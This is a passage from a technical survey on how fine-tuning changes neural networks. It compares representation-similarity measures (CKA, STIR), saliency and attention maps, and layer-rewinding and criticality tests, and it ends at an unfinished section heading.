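Goerttler and Obermayer used random labels to test what happens to pretrained features that don't help with the new task. They pretrained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on 5,000 more images from the same dataset. In some runs they added a random whole number from 0 to $d$ to each label, wrapping round after the tenth class. With $d = 0$ the labels stay correct, and with $d = 9$ they are completely random.

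With correct labels, the early layers hardly changed. The more random the labels were, the more the representations changed, including in the early layers. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the network's representation was more similar to the original untrained network's than to the pretrained network's. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that a network "unlearns" structure it can't use.

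These runs differed only in their labels, so they are good matched controls. They show that a network that starts from pretrained weights can lose its pretrained features, even when the images are of the same kind. The similarity to the untrained network is harder to interpret, because any representation that has lost its learned structure might resemble that of an untrained network. A comparison with a different untrained network would be useful.

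In networks that started from random weights, training on random labels had the opposite effect and left the early layers closer to their starting state. Goerttler and Obermayer also found that early layers change less than later ones in ordinary training from scratch. A small change in the early layers is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning reused pretrained features.

Fine-tuning the classifier on photographs of house numbers left its representation closer to the pretrained one than to the untrained one, although less clearly than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with correct labels did.

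### Shared invariances

Two layers can arrange a set of images in the same way but respond differently when the images change. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, studied this with a measure called STIR. For each image in a set $X$, a program searches for an altered image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of model 1. The altered images form a set $X'$, and the researchers then check whether model 2 also responds to both sets in the same way:

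$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

A high STIR score means that input changes that make no difference to model 1 make little difference to model 2. Unlike CKA, STIR depends on the order of the models. A low score means that fine-tuning has removed old invariances if the pretrained model is model 1, or created new ones if the fine-tuned model is model 1.

Merlin and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify CIFAR-10 images. The early layers hardly changed according to CKA, but according to STIR they lost and gained invariances about as much as the last layers did. CKA also showed more change after pretraining on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, while STIR showed less. One limitation of STIR is that its altered images need not resemble real photographs, so two models can receive a low score because of differences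 that never affect such photographs.

Merlin and colleagues also report that invariances moved towards the input during fine-tuning. Layers 6 to 12 of the pretrained model matched layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned model better than they matched the fine-tuned layers with the same numbers. But the gains in STIR were at most 0.06, so the movement was slight. Networks trained from random weights lost and gained far more invariances in their early layers than pretrained networks did, which suggests that fine-tuning reused much of what the pretrained early layers had learned.

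### Language models

Fine-tuning also tends to change a language model's last layers most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's representations before and after fine-tuning in four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The models were fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

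They also estimated which parts of each fine-tuned model mattered for the task. They masked the key words in the input and calculated how much worse the answer would be if a given connection carried the activations from the masked input instead of the normal ones. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the model's performance. These connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. A layer can be essential to a task but change little, perhaps because pretraining has already given it the right function.

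When two tasks depended on many of the same components, fine-tuning on one did more damage to the other. Li and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by freezing the shared components during fine-tuning, which shows that changes to these components caused part of the damage.

Large changes in late layers can also be unimportant. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) examined three older language models on twelve tasks. In almost all fine-tuned versions of two of them, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the later layers' representations were very similar to one another and unlike those of the early layers. The researchers could remove many of these later layers with little loss of performance and no further training.

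It may be possible to predict which layers fine-tuning will change most. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) used CKA to compare the layers of a single model and found that fine-tuning most modifies the layers where the representation shifts.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes a similar pattern in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. Two versions, fine-tuned to produce actions in different formats, differed mainly in the last third of their layers. Four models with the same format but different training tasks were more alike, with cosine similarities of at least 0.973 in the last layer and 0.998 in the middle one. However, these scores compare activations averaged over all the images, so a layer could lose the differences between images and still have the same average.

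### How CKA can mislead

In the example with four images, CKA was 0.71 after the layer lost the distinction between dark and light. Suppose instead that the second unit keeps working and the first unit's activations become ten times larger, while its outgoing weights become ten times smaller. The next layer receives the same input as before, so the network's function is unchanged. CKA is again 0.71, so the score alone doesn't show whether a layer has lost half of its information or none. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the CKA between two networks' representations can even be arbitrarily close to zero when the networks compute the same function.

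CKA can also stay close to 1 when a network loses a weak feature. If the second unit's activations had differed by only 0.6 between dark and light images before the unit became stuck, CKA would be 0.996. The network's output could still have depended on that difference, because the next layer can amplify a weak signal with large weights.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the inputs shift together. Let a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, at most half, keep their old activations while the others all move the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

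$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average activation pattern of the inputs that stayed, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all patterns, and $d$ is roughly the number of dimensions the representation uses. The formula also covers a single outlier, since moving one input away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001, so a single input can bring the score close to zero.

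In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, researchers shifted the last hidden layer's activations for a group of images, in a direction that didn't affect the boundaries between classes. The old and new activations then had a centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, of about zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90% accuracy.

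Davari and colleagues then trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its answers the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they maximized the scores between all its layers, and 85.4% after they minimized them. They could also make a chart of the scores between layers look like a Christmas tree. Training raised the scores by shifting the representations of some images of a single class away from all the others, much as the theory would suggest.

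Scores can also be too high. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a network trained normally, one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. The layers' filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. A high score between the early layers of a pretrained and a fine-tuned network is therefore weak evidence of inheritance unless an untrained network scores much lower.

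The number of inputs and the amount of noise also affect the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of CKA is too high for small samples, and recommends a corrected version that is close to zero when agreement is no better than chance. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce their CKA to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and $P$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.1.

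These failures may be uncommon in ordinary fine-tuning. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they studied may never occur in many applications, and CKA ranked the 48 fine-tuned CLIP models in nearly the same order as their retained ability. CKA is least reliable when the models come from different or unknown training procedures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared 14 language models in pairs, reports that models can have similar representations and still reason differently.

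Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. One alternative is orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Shenfeld and colleagues describe another, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both representations.

In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas used Procrustes distance and a related measure to track how the features of three image classifiers changed during fine-tuning. The two measures gave very similar results. When the new images were unlike ImageNet, the networks' features became less similar to the pretrained ones, even in the early stages of fine-tuning. But the learning rate for the most dissimilar dataset, pictures of fruit on a white background, was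 ten times higher than for the others, which may explain some of the extra change.

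## Comparing saliency maps before and after training

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the network's output. For a chest X-ray, it might show whether a diagnosis depended on the lungs or on a label in the corner of the film. If a network's maps look the same before and after fine-tuning, it is tempting to conclude that the network still works in the same way. *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (2026) calls for more explanation tools that compare successive versions of a model like this. (In research on human vision, "saliency" usually means something else, namely how likely a part of a picture is to attract a person's gaze.)

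### Three kinds of saliency map

The simplest map is the plain gradient. If $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on the input $x$, the map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation calculates these slopes as it does in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. For a network that computes $w \cdot x$, the map is $w$, so comparing gradient maps is the same as comparing weights. In a deeper network the map also depends on the image.

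The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, so shuffling or rescaling hidden units without changing that function does not change the saliency map. Such changes can, however, make weight comparisons and CKA misleading.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each of which is a coarse grid that shows where in the image the layer detected a certain feature. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over each grid, uses the result as that feature's weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

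$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the height and width of the grid. The ReLU removes places that count against the class. Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For example, an 18-layer ResNet gives a 7 by 7 map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels (Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues, *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, 2020).

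A plain gradient can miss an important pixel if the score has levelled off. Suppose that a class score equals the brightness of one pixel up to a brightness of 1, and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 2 the slope is zero, although the score would fall to zero if the pixel were black. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually a black one, to the actual image:

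$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,dt$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each pixel's difference from the baseline by that pixel's average slope. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the pixel a score of 1. All the pixels' scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

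### Comparing two maps

Both networks must receive the same images, and both maps must explain the same output. The second condition is hard to meet when fine-tuning has replaced the output layer. For example, a network pretrained on everyday photographs has no score for pneumonia. One solution is to train a new output layer on the new task with the pretrained layers frozen, make the first set of maps, and then fine-tune the whole network.

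Substituting a similar old class is riskier. *CASE* (2025) describes evidence that the maps from many saliency methods change little with the class they are meant to explain. Maps for two different classes could therefore match because of the method, even if the networks had little in common.

Next, the experimenter puts both maps on the same scale, often 0 to 1, and must decide how to handle negative scores. Taking absolute values treats a pixel that counted against the class the same as one that counted for it.

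Researchers then usually calculate a rank correlation (whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order), the overlap of the highest-scoring regions, or structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM takes matching patches $a$ and $b$ from the two maps and compares their averages, $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, and how their scores vary together:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)+\varepsilon_2}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)+\varepsilon_2}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar{a}\,\bar{b}+\varepsilon_1}{\bar{a}^2+\bar{b}^2+\varepsilon_1}$$

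The constants $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are small and prevent division by zero.

As an example, take a map with nine cells in which fine-tuning swaps the left and right columns:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}8&7&2\\6&5&1\\4&3&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&7&8\\1&5&6\\0&3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Each cell's score is also its rank, and the squared differences between the two maps add up to 154, so the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 154/(9 \times 80)$, or −0.28. The intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the number of cells in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If each region is its map's three highest cells, the two share one cell out of five, so the IoU is 0.20. If the regions instead include every cell above 20% of the maximum, each has seven cells and they share five out of nine, so the IoU is 0.56.

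| Measure | Score for A and B | Average if the cells of B are shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| SSIM, with the whole map as one patch | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the three highest cells | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Overlap of cells above 20% of the maximum | 0.56 | 0.64 |

All five scores are below their noise baselines, so the cosine of 0.62 is not evidence of considerable agreement. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two maps without negative values, and generous thresholds produce regions so large that they have to overlap.

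Two saliency maps can have a high cosine similarity even when their most salient regions overlap barely more than chance would predict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after all of the network's weights were randomised, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap of the top 10% of regions was 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance. The similarity between maps of unrelated images is a simple baseline for judging such scores. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps as its baseline.

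### Semantic drift in chest X-rays

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) use "semantic drift" to mean a change during fine-tuning in the visual evidence behind a network's answers. They studied three image classifiers (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) that were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity.

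For the first ten passes through the data, the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new output layer. They then unfroze the pretrained layers and trained for ten more passes at a tenth of the learning rate. They compared saliency maps from pass 8, when the networks still had their ImageNet features, with maps from pass 19. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so corrected mistakes can't explain the changes.

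The maps come from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM that weight the gradients differently. The overlap is between regions above 20% of the maximum. The last column shows how far the map's centre of mass moved, as a share of the image's diagonal.

| Method | Network | Overlap (IoU) | Correlation | Movement of centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 9.6% |
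| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 10.1% |
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 9.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 10.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 13.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | 13.6% |

InceptionV3 changed least when overlap was measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 changed least with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images alone, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stable explanations applies only to the saliency method used to support it.

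InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is fragile, however. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes by rarity, so tuberculosis contributes more than half of each average although it makes up 4% of the test images. In their statistical tests, the lead is only 0.019, and they class the effect as negligible.

The choice of measure matters even more than the choice of method. With both methods, ranking the networks by correlation instead of overlap reverses their order. ResNet50V2, which Elangovan and Ting describe as universally unstable, has the highest correlations.

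Large regions could explain this. If two unrelated regions each cover a share $p$ of the image, their overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, so regions that each covered about 87% of the image would have an overlap of 0.777 by chance. The centre of mass of a broad map is also close to the middle of the image, so it can't move far. InceptionV3's low correlation suggests that its high overlap under LayerCAM may be partly due to broad maps.

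Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that the networks' different patterns of connections explain the results. They compared only one fine-tuning run per architecture, so the differences could also come from the random seed. The experiment shows that maps can change considerably while the answers stay correct. They had no network trained from scratch, so they couldn't measure how much of the original similarity came from pretraining.

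### Similar maps from random weights

If similar saliency maps are good evidence that a network has kept its computation, then replacing its weights with random numbers should change its maps greatly. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on image classifiers, including an Inception network trained on ImageNet. They randomized the weights in stages, from the output layer back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals.

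When Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same maps throughout, even when no trained weights remained. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images. The guided backpropagation maps for these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

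The results for integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. With absolute values, the maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The resemblance remained because the formula multiplies the slopes by the input. On a handwritten digit with a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up even if the slopes are noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, without this multiplication, integrated gradients did respond to random weights.

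Edges can also appear in saliency maps without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The slope at each pixel depends only on which of the surrounding nine units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, but the pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proves more generally that methods like guided backpropagation can produce maps aligned with the input when the weights are random.

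Even with methods that respond to the weights, the maps of a trained network and a randomised copy are somewhat correlated. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised a network that recognises crop diseases and compared its maps with the originals on 40 images. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.39 after randomising only the final classifier and 0.18 after randomising the whole network. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.26. A rank correlation of 0.2 between the maps of a pretrained and a fine-tuned network would therefore not be evidence of inheritance in this setting.

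### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' tasks were partly responsible for the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and both maps may be right. To distinguish the networks, Yona and Greenfeld put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet to name the one that belonged to a certain group of classes. The fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while those of the pretrained network and a random one highlighted both. The difference was as clear with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient.

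The evidence consists of example images, but the argument matters for fine-tuning. When the old and new tasks both depend on the main object in the picture, we should expect similar maps even from networks that compute different things. A saliency map shows which pixels influenced the network's output, and a network that recognises a 3 uses much the same pixels as one that only determines whether the digit is larger than 4.

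A second objection is that the measure, SSIM, makes noisy saliency methods seem more sensitive to the weights than clean ones. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that pure noise gets close to the lowest possible SSIM, because it has no covariance with anything. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test, but when they blurred parts of the images to see which pixels affected the output, it identified those pixels better than the plain gradient did.

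Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the later layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so the grass should get a low score before and after randomisation. In ResNets, connections that skip over layers preserve even more. Randomising one layer left the output scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should have stayed similar. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its own randomisation test because Binder and colleagues showed how much can survive this procedure.

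Fine-tuning often changes the early layers least, and these layers alone can keep two saliency maps similar even if the later layers have learned to use the same features differently. This can happen even when the saliency method passes a randomisation test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such tests as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Different maps with the same decision

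It is also unsafe to infer from a changed saliency map that the network's output changed much, because a gradient can change a lot while the output hardly changes. Suppose that fine-tuning adds $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a network's score, where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel. The score changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by up to 1. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy for a similar reason, so a changed map may reflect tiny, rapid fluctuations in the score.

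Sometimes the network does use different evidence but reaches the same answer. If two pixels are always equally bright in real images, a network can switch from using one to using the other without changing its answers. Its saliency map will move entirely from the first pixel to the second. The network has kept its old function on real images, but the two versions would disagree about an image in which only one of the pixels was bright.

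A useful check is whether the features that the old map picked out still matter to the new network. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested this on a model retrained as its data changed. Explanations from before the change captured 72% to 77% as much of the retrained model's decision process as new explanations did. Most of the old evidence was therefore still relevant, which comparing the maps alone wouldn't have shown.

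Saliency maps can also stay stable because training left most of the network's weights unchanged. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined methods that adjust a trained classifier to new tissue images while it is in use. The maps changed most in two convolutional networks, where the adjustments affected features throughout the network. They stayed almost the same in three transformers, where most of the weights were frozen.

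### Saliency drift over a sequence of tasks

Changes in saliency maps can accumulate when a network learns many tasks in turn. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that explanations drifted as networks learned successive groups of classes, and they tested whether preventing this would reduce forgetting. Their networks already stored some old images and trained on them again. For each stored image, Ebrahimi and colleagues also kept the saliency map $\hat{s}$ from when the network first learned it, and added a penalty for departing from it:

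$$L_{\text{map}} = \text{average of } \|E(x)-\hat{s}\|_1 \text{ over the stored images}$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. On CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy over all the classes learned so far by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the maps' stability directly and accuracy changed with it. However, any penalty that limits how much the network changes might help a little. A control with the stored maps assigned to the wrong images would show whether the maps' content mattered.

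Preserving a saliency map can also preserve a network's reliance on the wrong features. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, point out that the stored map comes from the network itself. If the network relied on the foliage behind a bird when the map was saved, the penalty will preserve that reliance. The researchers instead used a language model to list typical features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a separate segmentation model to find them in the images. Training the network to concentrate on those regions gave higher accuracy and less forgetting than the earlier methods they tested, including those that store saliency maps, so preserving the features a network originally used is evidently not always the best way to maintain its performance.

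### Attention maps in language models

Researchers have made similar comparisons of attention maps in language models. A transformer layer contains several attention heads. For each word, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the words in the text, which determines how much information it takes from each. An attention map is the table of these weights. Unlike a saliency map, it doesn't show whether that information affected the final answer.

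In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) compared the attention maps of BERT, an influential early language model, before and after fine-tuning. The version they used had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They fine-tuned it separately on seven language tasks and calculated the cosine similarity between each head's old and new maps, averaged over many texts. On six of the tasks, the last two layers changed most. They concluded that these layers hold task-specific features, while the earlier ones provide more basic information.

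They also fine-tuned BERT from random weights. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, it reached 49.5% accuracy, compared with 84.4% from pretrained weights. But they compared only the scores of these networks, not their attention maps. Many heads mainly attend to the markers at the start and end of a sentence regardless of the text, so some of the similarity between maps may have little to do with useful knowledge.

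Kovaleva and colleagues' other experiments support this doubt. They disabled heads one at a time by making them attend equally to every word. On every task, disabling some heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 points. Disabling the whole first layer improved one task by 3.2 points, even though the early layers' maps had changed little. They had also found two heads in the pretrained model that linked words by meaning, such as "agitated" and the person who was agitated. Disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task, so the fine-tuned models didn't depend on it.

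Attention can also stay similar while representations change. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared several fine-tuned BERT models and found that the distances between their attention weights were mostly 0.0002 to 0.0004, while those between their later-layer representations reached 0.12. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but attention alone would have given little sign of how much the representations varied. *DeformAr* (2025) compares each head's attention maps, and the weights that produce them, before and after fine-tuning, which helps to show where a change came from.

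In image models, whether fine-tuning broadens or narrows attention may depend mainly on the task. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* measured how widely CLIP's attention spread over an image. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights at a high learning rate, the spread in the first four of twelve blocks stayed within 1.8% of its original value, while the spread in the last block fell by 18.5% on photographs of pets. In the main model, attention in the later blocks became broader in seven of eight setups with satellite images and in none of eight with pets. The researchers suggest that this is because land use is visible across a whole satellite image, whereas a pet occupies one part of a photograph. They conclude that the direction of the change reflects the task and the learning rate, not how much the model forgot.

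### Controls for a comparison of maps

Comparisons of saliency maps need the same controls as other comparisons, a network with random weights and one trained from scratch. If the experimenter froze the pretrained layers and trained a new output layer, the random network's layers should also be frozen and given a trained output layer, so that all the maps explain the same output. The random network's maps then show how much agreement comes from the images, the architecture and the saliency method. The from-scratch network's maps show how much comes from the new task.

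A second fine-tuning run with a different seed is also necessary. If fine-tuning changes the maps in a consistent way, the two fine-tuned networks should resemble each other more than either resembles the pretrained one. If they don't, much of the apparent drift may be random variation between runs. For example, DenseNet201's overlap of about 0.70 in the X-ray study would suggest a consistent change if two fine-tuned copies had an overlap of 0.95, but not if they had one of 0.60.

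Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with pairs of photographs included a pretrained, a fine-tuned and a random network, but not a second fine-tuned network or one trained from scratch. A network trained from scratch would probably also have highlighted the relevant photograph if it had learned the task, since the other photograph contains no information about the answer. Its saliency maps could then closely match the fine-tuned network's, even though it was never pretrained.

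## Setting layers back to their starting weights

To test whether a network needs the changes that training made to it, an experimenter can undo some of them. Comparing weights, representations or saliency maps can't show this. In rewinding, the experimenter sets one layer of a trained network back to its starting weights, leaves the other layers as they are, and measures the loss of accuracy without any further training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, used both rewinding and a harsher test that gives the layer fresh random weights from the same distribution as its starting weights.

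If a network stays accurate after one layer is set back to its starting weights, the other layers can do the task without what that layer learned. If it also stays accurate when the layer is given fresh random weights, the layer's particular starting values don't matter either. For some layers, accuracy holds with the starting weights but drops with fresh random ones. The rest of the network has then learned to work with that layer's original random weights, so it depends on them even though training has changed them.

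Rewinding a layer of a fine-tuned network returns it to its pretrained weights. If the network then performs the new task as well as before, the pretrained layer is still good enough for that task. The experimenter would have to test separately, on the old data, whether the network can still do the old task.

### Which layers tolerate rewinding

Zhang and colleagues first trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units to classify handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's weights with fresh random ones reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. Rewinding the first layer to its starting weights also reduced accuracy sharply, but rewinding any one of the later layers had little effect. The later layers' starting weights were good enough for this task once the first layer had learned to produce suitable activations. Rewinding reduced accuracy less in wider networks, and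 more when the same kind of network was trained on CIFAR-10, a harder task.

In VGG networks, an older kind of convolutional classifier, the sensitive layers were again near the input, but in ResNets they were spread through the network. A ResNet has several stages made up of blocks, and most blocks add their result to an unchanged copy of their input. The first block of each stage can't do this because it changes the size of the activations. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified, and its last three columns cover only blocks that aren't the first in their stage.

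| Dataset and network | Trained normally | One block rewound (average) | All blocks frozen at random weights during training | All blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
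| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Rewinding one block reduced accuracy less in deeper networks. When rewinding a block did little harm, giving it fresh random weights also did little harm, probably because the unchanged copy of the input carries most of the signal past the block. On CIFAR-10, networks trained without these blocks were almost as accurate as the full ones, so a harmless rewind may only mean that the network had more blocks than it needed. The error after removal is the same for all three ResNets because removing the blocks leaves the same small network. On ImageNet the blocks were more useful, and in the two deeper networks even freezing them at random weights worked much better than removing them.

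The output layer of the ResNets behaved differently. The networks still performed well when this layer was set back to its starting weights, but not when it was given new random weights, which suggests that the layers below had adapted to the original ones.

Weight decay steadily removes a network's starting weights, and Zhang and colleagues trained most of these networks without it. But the contrast between sensitive and tolerant layers was still clear when they added weight decay and batch normalisation.

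### Distance moved and sensitivity to rewinding

The layers most sensitive to rewinding were not consistently the ones that had moved furthest. In the digit network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relationship between a layer's sensitivity and either its typical change per weight or its largest single change. In a 16-layer VGG network, the layers near the output tolerated rewinding, which matched their small typical change but not the large changes in some of their weights. In ResNet-50, the sensitive layers had moved slightly further than the others, but the relationship became unclear with weight decay and batch normalisation.

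Distance therefore helps predict which layers tolerate a rewind in some networks but not others. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarises the finding as later layers that change a lot by both measures but still tolerate a rewind, which is a stronger claim than the VGG results support. However, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, also found that distance, measured by the largest singular value of each layer's update, failed to separate sensitive from tolerant layers in an 18-layer ResNet. The singular values of the weights themselves didn't separate them either.

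### Module criticality

A rewind tests only one alternative to the trained weights. Chatterji and colleagues proposed a measure, module criticality, that also takes account of the points in between. (A module here is a single convolutional or fully connected layer.) For layer $i$, it is

$$\mu_i = \min_{0\le\alpha,\sigma\le1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma^2} \;:\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(\theta_i^\alpha+u)\big]\le\varepsilon\right\}, \qquad \theta_i^\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0+\alpha\,\theta_i^F$$

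Here $\theta_i^0$ and $\theta_i^F$ are the layer's starting and final weights, and $\alpha$ is a position on the straight line between them, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The noise $u$ adds a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight in the layer. $L$ is the network's error on the training data when the other layers keep their trained values, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest average error allowed. Chatterji and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10% when they compared architectures. The result of the formula is the smallest value that any combination of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ gives while the average error is at most $\varepsilon$.

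A layer is therefore critical if it can't move far back towards its start, or if it can do so only when its weights are set very precisely. Suppose two layers have each moved a distance of 10. The first can go back to $\alpha = 0.2$ and tolerate noise of 0.1 there, so its criticality is $0.2^2 \times 10^2 / 0.1^2 = 400$. The second can go back only to $\alpha = 0.9$ and tolerates noise of 0.02 there, so its criticality is $0.9^2 \times 10^2 / 0.02^2 = 202{,}500$. A layer that can go all the way back has a criticality of zero, however far it moved in training.

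Chatterji and colleagues developed the measure to predict how well a network performs on new data. They added up the criticality of each network's layers and used the totals to rank nine architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The ranking put 28 of the 36 pairs in the right order, compared with 24 for a ranking by squared distance from the starting weights. So criticality contains some information that distance doesn't, although the advantage is modest and nine architectures are a small sample.

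### Rewinding a fine-tuned classifier

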